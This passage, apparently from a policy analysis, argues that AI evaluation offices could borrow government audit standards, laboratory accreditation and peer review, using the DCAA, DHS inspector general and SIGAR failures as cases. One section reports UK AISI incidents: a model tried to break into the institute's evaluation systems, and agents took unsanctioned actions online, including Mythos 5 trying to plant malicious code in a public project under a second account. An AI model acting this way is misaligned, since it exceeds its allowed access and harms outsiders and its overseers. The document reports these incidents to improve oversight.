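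2. **Assess the risks.** The office looks for anything with a reasonable possibility of happening and of harming an objective. It judges the likelihood before counting any precautions. An AI office might identify the risk that its scoring software counts cheating as success.
3. **Respond.** The office may not simply accept such a risk. It decides that a person will read the transcript of every successful run.
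4. **Monitor.** Someone who did not do the work, if possible, inspects finished evaluations. The inspector finds that in three of ten evaluations nobody read the transcripts.
5. **Find the cause.** The staff may not have known the rule, or the developer may have given them so little time that they skipped it.
6. **Fix the cause and check the fix.** A reminder would solve the first problem but not the second, which might need a rule that no result goes out before someone has read the transcripts. If the fix does not work, the office changes it.
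7. **Evaluate the system every year.** A named senior official decides whether it gives reasonable assurance of good work, gives it except for some severe but contained weaknesses, or does not give it.

An office that reaches the last of those conclusions has broken an unconditional requirement and must disclose this in its reports until it has corrected the problem. The official in charge needs enough authority and time for the job. The acting director of the US center also appears to run all of NIST, so somebody else there would probably have to do it.

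At least once a year, GAO also has offices collect written statements from their staff that they have followed the independence rules. A small office may let people monitor their own work, although this is less likely to uncover mistakes. CIGIE's *QMC Toolkit for Implementing Quality Risk Assessments* (2025) helps inspectors general with the risk assessment, and an AI office could start from it. But GAO warns that an office copying a generic template may miss procedures it needs.

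Finding the right cause is probably the hardest step, as UK AISI's experience suggests. On 21 July 2026, AISI described an earlier test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service and tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and the institute strengthened its security.

The incident involving outsiders began four days later. According to the paper that Willison quotes, the institute's agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times during 122 attempts at two hacking challenges from 25 to 28 July. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created a second account to vouch for it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything.

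Stronger defences were the right response if the first case happened because of a weak point in the institute's defences. If it happened because agents with internet access leave the bounds of a task when they get stuck, the institute also needed to restrict that access or monitor the agents as they worked. Only the second diagnosis would have helped protect outsiders in late July, though the institute may not have had time to act on it, and hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was.

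### Would laboratory accreditation be better?

AI evaluators could object that they run tests rather than audits, and that laboratories already have an international standard. ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, sets requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory meets those requirements for particular kinds of test.

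The standard is much more demanding than GAGAS about measurement. A laboratory has to validate a new method by showing that it suits its intended use. It also has to evaluate the uncertainty of its results, while GAGAS only allows auditors to use statistics where appropriate. Where it can, the laboratory must compare its results with those of other laboratories, often through proficiency tests in which several laboratories measure the same item. If it declares that something passes or fails, it needs a documented rule that accounts for the uncertainty. In the example, the rule might be to report "below 40%" only when the whole interval is below 40%.

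A proficiency test could reveal errors that confidence intervals do not account for. Suppose two institutes separately tested the same model on the same 50 tasks, and one found a success rate of 30% and the other 56%. The difference would most likely mean that the second institute was better at getting the model to perform. The joint American and British study of Kimi K3 did not provide such a comparison, because the two offices published a shared assessment.

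NIST has some of what a proficiency test would need. Its new AI Technology Evaluation tests developers' models on unseen "blind data" with common measures and scoring, according to Defense One (2026). It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. However, the programme uses a single tester to compare models, and a proficiency test would need several testers to evaluate the same model.

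| | ISO/IEC 17025 | GAGAS |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Validation before use | Valid evidence, with the method left to judgment |
| Uncertainty | An evaluation for each kind of test | A description of significant limitations |
| Agreement between testers | Proficiency tests or similar comparisons | No direct equivalent |
| Independence | Impartiality, which a company's own laboratory can satisfy | Independence from the audited body, including structural tests |
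| Main reader | The customer who ordered the test | Officials, legislators and the public |
| The subject's views | A complaints procedure | Comments in the report itself |

Accreditation would leave other gaps. The standard treats most of what a laboratory learns as the customer's confidential information, so it offers little help to an office whose minister wants to suppress a result. It also deals mainly with whether a result of 30% is a sound measurement, and less with whether that result justifies a public warning. And accreditation works best when methods stay the same for years, while an AI benchmark can become useless within months if models train on its questions or solve them all. Some laboratories have flexible-scope accreditation, which lets them change methods within agreed limits, but assessors would need experience in AI evaluation that few people have.

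The objection therefore holds for measurement but is much weaker for reporting. An office could validate its methods and join proficiency tests as a laboratory does, and still follow GAGAS when it draws conclusions and publishes them. It could do both without formal accreditation. If the US center wanted accreditation, it should seek it outside its own agency, NIST, because NIST runs one of the main American programmes for accrediting laboratories.

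## The record of federal audit offices

US government auditors have worked under GAGAS for decades, so their record gives some idea of what its rules achieve in practice. Inspectors general recommend tens of billions of dollars in savings each year. But two federal audit offices have had to withdraw 93 reports between them, mostly because the evidence did not support the conclusions.

### Seventeen dollars for every dollar spent

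CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* puts the potential savings from inspectors general's work in fiscal year 2025 at about $65.6 billion. Their offices had about 13,800 employees and a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, so the potential savings were about $17 for every dollar of budget.

| Part of the total | Fiscal 2025 | What it counts | Why real savings may be lower |
|---|---|---|---|
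| Funds put to better use | $22.9 billion | Money an agency could save or spend better by following a recommendation | The agency may reject the recommendation or never carry it out |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | Spending that looks improper or lacks supporting records | The records may turn up, or the agency may fail to recover the money |
| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | Fines, restitution and settlements, plus voluntary repayments | Defendants may never pay |

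The Agriculture Department's inspector general identified more than $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief programme for farm and food workers. The agency in charge could not show how it had made sure that 15 grantees used the money for authorised purposes. That is a serious failure of control, but some grantees may have spent the money properly.

The audit figures may also count some results twice, because more than one inspector general can report the same contract audit. They vary a great deal from year to year. Funds put to better use fell from $74.6 billion in fiscal 2023 to $26.4 billion in fiscal 2024. A few very large recommendations probably explain most of the change, since inspectors general are unlikely to have become that much less useful in a year.

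If only a tenth of the 2025 total turned into real savings, the offices would still have returned about $1.70 for every dollar spent on them. But the total does not measure the quality of their work, since a recommendation from an unsound audit adds as much to it as one from a sound audit.

This also makes it hard to find out whether an office does worse when its head has little protection or when an acting head fills a vacancy. Comparing an office's output before and during a vacancy can mislead, because reports published during a vacancy often rest on earlier work, and budget cuts may arrive at the same time, as they did after the removals of January 2025. An office can also publish more reports by asking easier questions. The IGs and staff who told GAO that acting heads have the same powers as permanent ones know the work well, but they were partly judging themselves. To find out whether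 an office's conclusions are sound, someone has to read the files behind them, as GAO did at the Defense Contract Audit Agency.

### Complaints from California

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits US Defense Department contractors. In 2007 it had about 3,500 auditors, who carried out some 40,000 audits a year. A contractor whose billing system they rated "adequate" could qualify to send invoices to the payment office without a government check first. Auditors also relied on that rating to justify less testing in later audits, so one unsound rating could weaken several of them.

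Auditors at two of DCAA's California offices complained to GAO's fraud hotline, and GAO later heard similar concerns about a third. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008) describes its investigation. GAO examined 14 audits from the first two offices and the pricing work of the third, grouped them into 13 cases, and interviewed more than 50 people. It substantiated the complaints in every case. In all 14 audits, the working papers did not adequately support the published opinion.

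Before one audit of how one of the five largest government contractors estimated its costs, the head of the local DCAA office agreed that the company would know which estimates the auditors would examine. The company could correct those estimates after DCAA commented on them, and the auditors would judge only the corrected versions. An AI office would do much the same if it gave a developer the test questions and let it adjust the model until the answers were acceptable.

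The company still could not produce estimates that met the rules, and the auditors drafted an opinion of "inadequate in part". After the company objected, the head of the office replaced the supervisor and threatened the senior auditor with personnel action if the draft did not change. The new supervisor issued an "adequate" opinion without documenting enough support for it.

In another case, auditors drafted a report citing six significant deficiencies in a company's billing system. One had let the company overcharge the government by $246,000, and another might have led to $3.5 million more in overcharges. Managers replaced the auditor and the supervisor. The new team changed the opinion from "inadequate" to "inadequate in part" and then to "adequate", and DCAA let the company bill directly. The Defense Department's inspector general recommended withdrawing the report, but DCAA took more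 than a year to do so.

DCAA later concluded that the $3.5 million finding had come from a flawed audit procedure, so the second team may have been right to doubt it. Their mistake was to replace it with an equally weak reassurance when they could have ordered more tests. Supervisors sometimes have to overrule their staff. Government Executive's *IG finds scattered workforce issues at Defense audit agency* (2009) reports that the Defense Department's IG later accepted this, as long as supervisors support and document the change.

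At the third office, the pressure came from the government's own contracting officers, who wanted to start negotiating prices. A supervisor told GAO that contracting officers sometimes asked for a report in as few as 20 days, based on whatever information the auditor had by then, and asked the auditor not to mention a scope limitation. Two supervisors signed 62 pricing reports, which supported negotiations over more than $6.4 billion. They assigned 18 of the audits to trainees without proper supervision, and generally did not review the final working papers until after the reports were issued.

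DCAA accepted that some of the audits had shortcomings but disagreed with the "totality" of GAO's conclusions. It found no evidence that supervisors had "willfully" removed findings, and pointed out that the 13 cases were a very small part of the three offices' work. The last point was a fair criticism because GAO had found the cases through complaints. They showed that serious failures had happened, but not how common they were.

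### Sixty-five of 69

GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) reports on a broader review. GAO picked seven offices from DCAA's five regions and examined 69 assignments they completed in fiscal years 2004 to 2006. Of these, 37 were audits of companies' internal controls, and 32 dealt with costs, such as checks on invoices the government had already paid.

GAO found serious deficiencies in 65 of the 69 assignments (94%) and lesser ones in the other four. DCAA did too little testing to support its conclusions in 33 of the 37 control audits and in all 32 cost assignments. GAO found that DCAA had compromised its independence in seven of the control audits. DCAA had not claimed to follow GAGAS in 26 of the cost assignments, so not all 65 were breaches of those standards. GAO objected to some of these exemptions because other officials relied on the results as if they came from audits.

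The 94% figure describes only GAO's sample, which was not random. GAO deliberately chose offices that mostly gave clean opinions, because contracting officers rely on such opinions for years. If weak testing tends to produce clean opinions, these offices probably had more weak audits than average. But DCAA's own quality reviewers found problems elsewhere too. Of the 40 offices they reviewed in fiscal 2007 and 2008, 19 had at least two audits with two or more significant breaches of GAGAS or DCAA policy. DCAA still rated 18 of those 19 offices satisfactory.

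Many auditors had tested only two, three or five transactions. One company billed the government $1.1 billion a year and had submitted 222 invoices over the period under review. The auditor selected three of them, worth $88,000 in total, tested the first and did only limited work on the other two. DCAA then concluded that it could keep relying on the company's procedures.

Three correct invoices are weak evidence about the rest. If a share *p* of all invoices contains errors, the chance that *n* randomly chosen invoices are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The federal audit manual that GAO cites sets a minimum sample of 45 for this kind of test. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 45 correct invoices is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so 45 correct invoices give 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Three correct invoices give 90% confidence only that it is below 54%. Even that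 overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes random selection and the auditor chose the three invoices by judgment.

Several cases resemble the threats that GAGAS lists. DCAA auditors criticised one large contractor's billing system in 2005, then helped the company write new policies. The next year DCAA audited those policies and found the system adequate, an example of self-review. At another company, an auditor skipped some tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it". The auditors then waited seven months for that company to fix its problems before reporting that its system was adequate.

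In the worst case, auditors worked for nearly two years and found eight significant deficiencies in the accounting system of a contractor in Iraq. After the company objected, DCAA dropped five of them and downgraded the other three to suggestions without adequate evidence for the changes. A supervisor told the lead auditor to copy a previous supervisor's signature onto new working papers, which made it look as if that person had approved them. DCAA later promoted the supervisor who gave this instruction to quality assurance manager for the whole western region.

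By the end of July 2009, DCAA had rescinded 80 reports, 62 because of the 2008 investigation and 18 because of the later review. (GAO does not say that the first 62 are the 62 pricing reports.) The total understates the problem, because headquarters let local offices decide whether to withdraw their own reports. DCAA had still not rescinded 15 of the 33 unsupported control audits when GAO finished its draft.

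GAO did not repeat any of the audits, so nobody knows how much the government overpaid as a result. In one case, though, DCAA tested fewer than 20 of a company's 5,530 invoices and found its procedures reliable. A year later, a separate GAO audit found that the company had overcharged the FBI by more than $400,000 during the same period, partly for improper first-class travel.

### How the targets worked

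DCAA's managers wanted more than 30,000 assignments a year from about 3,600 auditors. They measured the cost of each audit hour, the dollars audited per hour and how many days it took to finish a pricing report. The Defense Business Board, which advises the Defense Department, found that none of DCAA's 24 performance measures addressed audit quality. Several managers told GAO that they feared the government would outsource their work and that they wanted to show DCAA was productive and cheap.

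For an individual auditor, these goals became a fixed number of hours for each audit. Diem Thi Le, a senior auditor with 19 years at the agency, testified that pressure to close audits often kept auditors from following their instincts, according to Government Executive's *Defense audit agency rapped by senators, whistleblowers* (2008). GAO found a case that closely matches Le's account. An auditor asked for more hours because the Army was investigating the company for fraud, and drafted an "inadequate" opinion. The supervisor and the office manager overturned it. DCAA also lowered the auditor's performance rating for testing too much and going over budget, and the auditor left the agency.

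Auditors at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) who wanted to keep a good rating could do fewer tests or work unpaid hours. Either way, their timesheets showed that the audit had taken no more than its budgeted hours. DCAA's records therefore understated how long a sound audit took, and any plan based on them would also allow too little time.

An "adequate" opinion also saved auditors work. Under the rules at the time, a supervisor could often sign an "adequate" report alone. Any other opinion required a more senior signature, a follow-up audit within six months and more testing in later audits. If a company lost the right to bill directly, DCAA had to check the company's invoices. An auditor short of time had good reasons to prefer "adequate", even if nobody at the company had complained.

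Staff shortages made this worse. Defense contract spending rose from $171 billion in fiscal 2002 to $383 billion in fiscal 2008, while the number of auditors hardly changed. But the shortage does not explain how DCAA used the hours it had. One office spent 530 hours auditing the billing system of a research center that did not have one. Another gave new recruits their own audits almost immediately, and its nomination for a team award listed this as an achievement because it avoided "dependency issues".

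### What DCAA changed

In September 2008 DCAA dropped 18 of its performance measures and set nine for the next year. GAO telephoned auditors at 15 offices, and those at 13 said the limits on hours had eased, although one added that the pressure to meet them was still strong. DCAA also required office managers to sign every report. Auditors who disagreed with a supervisor about a draft opinion could now take the dispute as far as the agency's director.

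Some of DCAA's changes were flawed. It set a goal that 45% of reports should contain findings. GAO replied that auditors should report whatever a sound audit finds. A quota could push auditors to exaggerate small problems, much as the old targets had pushed them to overlook large ones. DCAA also ranked its new head of quality assurance below the regional directors whose work that person had to criticise. It resisted advice to plan its audits by risk, which might have let it do fewer audits.

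The number of reports fell anyway, to 11,610 in fiscal 2010. The DoD Inspector General's *Monitoring of the Quality of the Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2013) examined 50 reports from the first half of that year and found that auditors had not exercised professional judgment in 37 of them. Auditors had done much of the fieldwork before the reforms took hold, so this finding is not good evidence that the reforms failed. The IG's report was two years late because IG staff had been busy with hotline complaints. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon’s Internal Feud Over Contract Auditing Takes a New Twist* (2013), DCAA's chief objected to this criticism of old work.

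The 2013 results show more clearly what went wrong in each audit. Of the 50 assignments, 39 fell short on evidence, 41 on supervision and 34 on planning, but only five on independence. DCAA's weak position in the department may have contributed to the other failures, since auditors who fear their managers tend to test less. Still, most of the failures the reviewers found were poor audit work that could happen in any office.

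DCAA's internal reviewers had meanwhile become much stricter. A few years earlier they had rated nearly every office satisfactory, but in fiscal 2010 they concluded that half of the assignments they examined did not show professional judgment. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the rise in recorded failures probably meant that the quality system had begun to work.

### Thirteen reports on disasters

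The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had the legal protections that DCAA lacked, but still published unsound reports. The office sent teams of auditors to disaster sites to examine the work of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which organises the government's response. Between 2012 and 2017 it published 13 reports that praised FEMA's initial response to events such as Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 floods in Louisiana, and it later retracted all 13.

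An internal review by the office, DHS OIG (2019), found that the reports lacked sufficient and appropriate evidence for their conclusions. It attributed this to a flawed report model and to changes that senior leaders had communicated and managed poorly. It also found failures in planning, supervision and referencing.

The changes began in 2011. Government Executive (2019), quoting the review, reports that the teams' aim shifted from promoting an effective response to judging whether the response had been effective. The office never set criteria for judging this. Auditors also began to write the reports to a formula that gave them "a generally positive focus", and staff came to think of them as "feel good" reports.

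John Kelly, one of the two officials behind the 2011 changes, was acting inspector general by the time of the review and took no part in it. He retired in June 2019, days after the review became public. According to the Press Herald, The Washington Post had reported that he overrode auditors who found problems with FEMA's work. HSToday reported that he denied ordering staff to misrepresent the response.

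The published summary of the review does not accuse anyone of ordering false findings. The people who wrote it worked in the office that Kelly led, so they may have been cautious about motives. But the failure did not require such an order. Auditors with no definition of "effective" and a template written for good news could write a favourable report in good faith, and the people who should have checked it against the evidence did not do so properly.

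Replacing Kelly did not solve the office's problems. In 2021 GAO found long-standing weaknesses in its management and operations, and concluded that the office was "not well positioned to fulfill its oversight mission" unless it addressed them.

### One office with legal protection and one without

| | DCAA | Homeland Security IG |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A departmental order, which the department could change without notice | The Inspector General Act |
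| Choice of head | The Secretary of Defense appointed and could remove the director | The president appoints the IG with the Senate's consent |
| Budget | Part of a larger defence account, from which the department could move money | A separate appropriation |
| Main pressure on findings | Output targets, contractors and contracting officers | A report model that favoured good news |
| Main failure in the work | Too few tests, and changes without evidence | No criteria, and too little evidence |
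| Internal checks | Reviewers recorded serious breaches but passed the offices | Supervision and referencing failed |
| Reports withdrawn | 80 | 13 |

After the DCAA scandal, GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the agency some of the protections that inspectors general have, including notice to Congress before a director's removal, a separate budget and its own lawyers. These would probably have helped. The DCAA director complained that Defense Department lawyers had given questionable advice to a local supervisor without the director's knowledge, and the department had often moved money between DCAA and its other activities.

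GAO also warned that moving DCAA elsewhere in the government would not ensure effective audits unless the agency first corrected its mission and management. The Homeland Security case supports this warning. The department's IG office published conclusions that its evidence could not support, even though it already had most of the protections that GAO proposed for DCAA and, for several of the years in question, a permanent head, John Roth.

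These two failures show that legal independence is not enough on its own. A law can stop a minister from changing a finding, but it can't ensure that an auditor tests 45 invoices instead of three or that a supervisor asks what "effective" means. The failures can't show how much independence helps, because the comparison leaves out the protected offices that did good work.

Independence may do more to help an office admit its mistakes. The Homeland Security office published a review that criticised changes its own acting head had made. DCAA left one report in place for more than a year after the Defense Department's IG recommended withdrawing it, and some of its managers tried to intimidate staff who spoke to investigators. This is only a guess from two cases, and the Homeland Security office's candour might owe more to the people who worked there than to the law.

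### Reporting before a release date

Any lesson for AI offices is an inference, since nobody has publicly documented a similar failure at the US center or the UK institute. DCAA's pricing audits are probably the closest parallel. Contracting officers needed an audit report before they could negotiate, and an AI office's findings are most useful before a developer releases its model. In both cases, someone outside the office sets the deadline, and the people waiting for the report would often be glad if it found no problem.

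The DCAA record suggests that an office that evaluates AI systems should meet a fixed deadline by answering fewer questions, not by gathering less evidence for each answer. If it has time for a sound test of hacking or chemistry but not both, it should choose one and report that it did not test the other. It would be best to choose before any results come in, because an evaluator who sees an awkward early result might use the deadline as an excuse to leave that test unfinished.

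The office also needs honest records of how long its work takes. An office with ten evaluators who can each spend 210 days a year on testing has 2,100 days of staff time. If a sound evaluation takes 60 of those days, the office can do 35 a year. If its superiors promise 42, each evaluation gets only 50 days. The evaluators will probably save the missing ten days on work that readers do not see, such as reading transcripts or trying better prompts. At the end of the year the timesheets will show 50 days per evaluation, and the next plan will use that figure. Unpaid evening work would also hide the shortage, so the office should record those hours too.

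Counting evaluations is harmless if nobody's job or budget depends on the count. NIST reasonably announced in May 2026 that its center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but that number would make a bad target. A target for the share of tests that find a danger would be no better, for the reason GAO gave about DCAA's 45% figure.

A reassuring result should need at least as much approval as an alarming one. AI offices are likely to drift towards requiring more approval for alarming results, because a finding of danger leads to meetings with ministers and a dispute with the developer, while a finding of no danger lets everyone move on to the next model. DCAA's old rules on signatures had the same bias. An AI office could adopt DCAA's later rule that the manager signs every report, and let evaluators take a disagreement about a draft to the head of the office. The file should keep the original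 finding, any change to it and the evidence for the change. Reviewers could then tell whether a supervisor had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure.

The comparison with DCAA has limits. Its auditors repeated similar procedures thousands of times, while an AI office does far fewer evaluations and has to invent many of its methods, so few of its staff will face as much routine work. But a small office has less spare capacity, and two important AI releases in the same month could create as much pressure as a yearly quota.

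Slower work also carries a risk, because a finding that arrives three weeks after a release may come too late for the first people the model harms. An office could reduce this risk by publishing a short report before the release that covers only the finished tests, and a fuller one afterwards. This would work reasonably well for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an office short of time should probably finish its tests of those models first.

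## Peer review and what it can detect

DCAA's internal reviewers recorded serious breaches of the standards and still rated nearly every office satisfactory. Any office that grades itself can do this, so GAGAS requires audit organisations to undergo outside review as well. Audit peer reviewers study how an office works and read a sample of its finished audits, whereas the referees of a scientific paper read one manuscript before publication.

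### What the reviewers do

GAO requires this outside review unconditionally. Reviewers determine whether the office designed its quality system suitably and whether its staff followed it. An office needs a review at least every three years, and each review generally covers one year of work, so two years in three may go unexamined. A new office's first review must cover a period that ends within three years of its first GAGAS audit. If UK AISI had followed GAGAS from when it began testing in November 2023, its first review period would have had to end by November 2026.

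The reviewers must be independent of the office, its staff and the audits they review. As a team, they also need to know GAGAS, government auditing and how to conduct a peer review. An office that belongs to a recognised body, such as CIGIE or the international organisation of national audit offices, follows that body's peer review programme. Other offices can choose their own reviewers, such as an accounting firm, which gives them some room to choose lenient ones.

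Reviewers check a sample of audits. They judge where serious failures are most likely, then choose audits that represent the office's different types of work. Many of GAO's risk factors would apply to AI testing, including new staff, a first audit of its kind, political sensitivity and a tight budget. Reviewers also interview staff and read training and independence records. They may examine audits that the office abandoned, because the files may show that someone outside the office stopped the work.

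| Rating | What the reviewers concluded | What the office does next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The system gives reasonable assurance of sound work | Publishes the report |
| Pass with deficiencies | The system gives that assurance except for the problems described | Publishes the report and replies in writing with corrective actions, target dates or both |
| Fail | The system as a whole does not give that assurance | The same, with more reason to ask whether it can take on further audits |

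Reviewers can find several problems and still give an office a pass, as long as none of the problems could leave it without reasonable assurance of meeting the standards in an important respect. They usually report these lesser problems in a separate letter, which the office does not have to publish.

GAO also tells auditors who use another office's work to ask for that office's latest peer review report. A minister who receives an AI office's findings could do the same, if the office had such a report.

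### How inspectors general review one another

According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1988 law requires a federal audit body to review each IG office's internal controls and its compliance with audit standards. CIGIE's audit committee runs the programme and schedules the reviews for most offices. Central scheduling should make it harder for two offices to agree to review each other leniently. Small offices take part too. GAO's *Peer Review Reports* shows that the IG of the Government Publishing Office reviewed GAO's own IG in 2024 and gave it a rating of pass.

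CIGIE's *IG Peer Reviews* has separate guides and schedules for audits, investigations, and inspections and evaluations, because each kind of work has its own standards. Reviewers of inspections use CIGIE's "Blue Book". *Peer Reviews*, a page from the IG of AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, explains that an office gets a full inspection review only if it issued at least one Blue Book report in the previous three years. Otherwise, reviewers check only whether its written policies are consistent with the standards. An office that evaluates AI systems would probably need its own guide, since none of these covers elicitation or how to score a model's answers.

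CIGIE rewrote its audit guide in March 2026 to match the new quality management rules. Its *Update of the Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (2026) describes a move away from checklists towards asking whether an office has identified the risks to its own work. The new guide still includes checklists, and it is too early to know whether reviewers will behave differently.

CIGIE's peer review page does not list how many offices receive each rating. Jon Rymer, then chair of CIGIE's audit committee and IG of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told a Senate subcommittee that the "vast majority" had historically been passes (Rymer, 2010, *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan*). His statement is old and includes no percentage, and a few recent passes, such as the one for GAO's IG, are no substitute for a full count. If nearly every office still passes,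 the rating does little to help readers tell an excellent office from a mediocre one, and the text of the report becomes much more important.

### The Afghanistan inspector general

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) oversaw $56 billion in spending. In February 2010 its head, Arnold Fields, asked CIGIE to review the whole office, at least 18 months before its first reviews were due. CIGIE had never received such a request. Seven IG offices supplied 26 people, who worked in Virginia and Kabul and separately reviewed SIGAR's audits, investigations and general management.

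Rymer's seven-member team spent almost four months on the audits. SIGAR's draft manual covered what GAGAS required, but the staff often ignored it:

- nobody had approved eight of the ten audit plans that the team examined, and managers approved the other two only 4 and 31 days before the final reports came out;
- seven of the 12 reports did not clearly present the elements of a finding, and in six of those seven the recommendations did not follow logically from the findings;
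- for five audits, nobody had completed the independent check of the report against the evidence;
- the office had no working programme for inspecting its own audits.

SIGAR's audit managers said they had put productivity first, much as DCAA's managers had. The reviewers rated the office "pass with deficiencies", which seems generous given that the recommendations in half of its reports did not follow from the findings. A reader who saw only the rating would have missed how serious the problems were, but the reviewers also published the problems, and SIGAR accepted all of the reviewers' recommendations.

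The review of investigations was harsher, partly because its only possible results were "in compliance" and "not in compliance". *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan* (Moore, 2010), testimony to the same hearing, reports ten findings and a result of "not in compliance". Richard Moore was the IG of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, and chaired CIGIE's investigations committee. He sent the report to the Attorney General, who could suspend the office's law enforcement powers. The Justice Department decided to wait for a short follow-up review.

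SIGAR also hired a contractor, JES PLLC, to monitor its response. JES produced its *Independent Monitor Final Report* in October 2010. Because SIGAR was paying the monitor, the self-interest threat remained even though the monitor was called independent.

Four senators, one Democrat and three Republicans, asked President Obama to dismiss Fields. They cited mounting evidence of incompetence and mismanagement, according to *Senators seek removal of Special IG for Afghanistan Reconstruction*, from Senator Charles Grassley's office. Fields resigned in January 2011. The White House's *Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction Submits Resignation* (2011) praised the office's work. Government Executive's *Afghan reconstruction watchdog resigns* (2011) reported that an administration official denied anyone had pushed Fields out. The reviews probably contributed to his resignation,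 but senators had been criticising the office's weak record for months.

Peer reviewers cannot dismiss anyone or force an office to change. Their findings on SIGAR mattered because the Attorney General could respond to one report by withdrawing the office's law enforcement powers, and senators could use all the reports to press the president. An AI evaluation office has no law enforcement powers to lose, so the effect of a bad review would depend more on legislators and the press.

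### An "adequate" opinion on DCAA

DCAA's outside reviewer was the Defense Department's own IG. On 1 May 2007, about a year before GAO's first report on the agency, the IG's office judged DCAA's quality system "adequate". Gordon Heddell, by then the department's IG, defended the basis for that opinion in testimony to the Senate (Heddell 2009, *Defense Contract Audit Agency*), saying the reviewers had found ten deficiencies but did not consider them serious enough, taken together, to affect the system as a whole.

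The opinion covered work up to September 2006, a period that overlapped with the assignments in which GAO later found serious deficiencies, although the two examinations did not necessarily cover the same audits. The IG's reviewers had noticed some of the same weaknesses. In their report, they recommended better guidance on planning, on tests for fraud and on how auditors recorded their sampling. They also questioned DCAA's practice of letting quality reviewers from one of its divisions lead the headquarters reviews of that division's own offices. The reviewers offered the changes as ways to "help maintain an adequate opinion".

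That wording suited an agency that had come to treat the opinion as a target. In a performance assessment, the White House recorded that DCAA had met its goal of an "unqualified opinion" in 2003 and 2006, and explained that such an opinion meant full compliance with "no reportable deficiencies". The May 2007 report, however, included ten deficiencies. According to GAO, DCAA again made an unqualified peer review opinion one of its performance measures after the scandal. This is a reasonable goal, but it gives an office a reason to argue with its reviewers about the rating.

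The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2006) had given DCAA's reviewer, the Defense IG's audit office, an unmodified opinion for the year to March 2006, with the usual warning that departures from a quality system may go undetected. DCAA's audits were unsound even though each office in the chain had passed its review.

Heddell told DCAA that the opinion would expire on 26 August 2009, and called this an "extraordinary action". The action came 13 months after GAO's first report, and the next review was due to cover the period ending that September, so the old opinion had little time left. Heddell also told DCAA to disclose the problem. According to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, DCAA's website and every later audit report mentioned the expired review. Contracting officers therefore got this warning only after relying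 on the opinion for more than two years.

DCAA asked GAO to delay the next review by at least two years so it could finish its reforms. Heddell was not convinced this was the right strategy. Government Executive reported in 2013 that DCAA had still not received a new opinion. The agency kept auditing throughout. DCAA's *External Peer Review* lists its next rating, as of June 2013, as a pass with one deficiency. In September 2025 DCAA received a pass without a letter of comment, meaning the reviewers had no lesser findings to add.

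### Five evaluations out of 40

Suppose an AI office has completed 40 evaluations, four of them seriously flawed, and the reviewers draw five at random. The chance that the first is sound is 36/40. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 35/39, and so on. The chance that all five are sound is:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

The sample therefore has about a 43% chance of including at least one of the four flawed evaluations. If the reviewers sampled ten evaluations, the chance would rise to 70%, and they would need to sample 17 to reach 90%.

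Reviewers also have to recognise a flaw when they see one. If they noticed each flawed evaluation in the sample only half the time, their chance of finding at least one would fall from 43% to about 23%. A pass would then be weak evidence that all 40 evaluations were sound.

Sampling more heavily from the riskiest work can greatly increase the chance that reviewers examine a flawed evaluation. Suppose the reviewers identify ten evaluations as risky, perhaps because the office had less than a week with the model or was using a new test, and three of the four flawed evaluations are among them. If the reviewers take four evaluations from this group and one from the other 30, they have about an 84% chance of including at least one flawed evaluation.

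If reviewers misjudge the risk, the same approach does worse than a random sample. If all four flawed evaluations are among the 30 that looked safe, the chance of picking one falls to 13%, because only one of the five reviewed comes from that group. This could easily happen if the office took great care with its politically sensitive tests but treated routine ones casually. Reviewers could guard against this by choosing some evaluations for risk and drawing the rest at random from the whole list.

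Reviewers who select evaluations by risk also can't use the results to estimate how much of the office's work is flawed. If two of the five they select are flawed, it doesn't follow that 40% of all the office's evaluations are. A random sample would support such an estimate, although a very rough one with only five evaluations.

The IG's reviewers saw problems in DCAA's audits but wrongly decided that, taken together, they were not significant. Bad luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the opinion on DCAA. Even if only half of DCAA's audits had serious deficiencies, a far lower rate than in GAO's sample, five random audits would have included at least one deficient audit about 97% of the time. A larger sample would not necessarily have changed the reviewers' minds.

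### Friendly reviewers, paperwork and slow cycles

The most obvious criticism of peer review is that reviewers have a reason to be lenient, because they will later be reviewed themselves, perhaps by a friend of the office they criticised. A high pass rate could reflect this leniency, but it could also mean that most offices do decent work. Some evidence comes from a related activity, the handling of misconduct complaints against IGs and their senior staff by CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which is made up mostly of other IGs. Government Executive (2026) reported that GAO found CIGIE often failed to follow its own procedures for these cases. From 2020 to 2025 the committee received more than 16,200 complaints and completed 15 investigations. Many of the complaints were no doubt baseless, but a CIGIE employee was dismissing those that seemed frivolous without the legal review that CIGIE's policy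 required.

Defenders of peer review can fairly point to SIGAR, where IGs wrote a damaging report about another IG and sent it to the Attorney General. But SIGAR was an easy office to criticise, since it was young, had asked for the review and was already in trouble with the Senate. The IGs might have found it harder to criticise a large and respected office. Reviewers from outside the profession would never face a review themselves, but they are not obviously better, because few of them know enough about the work.

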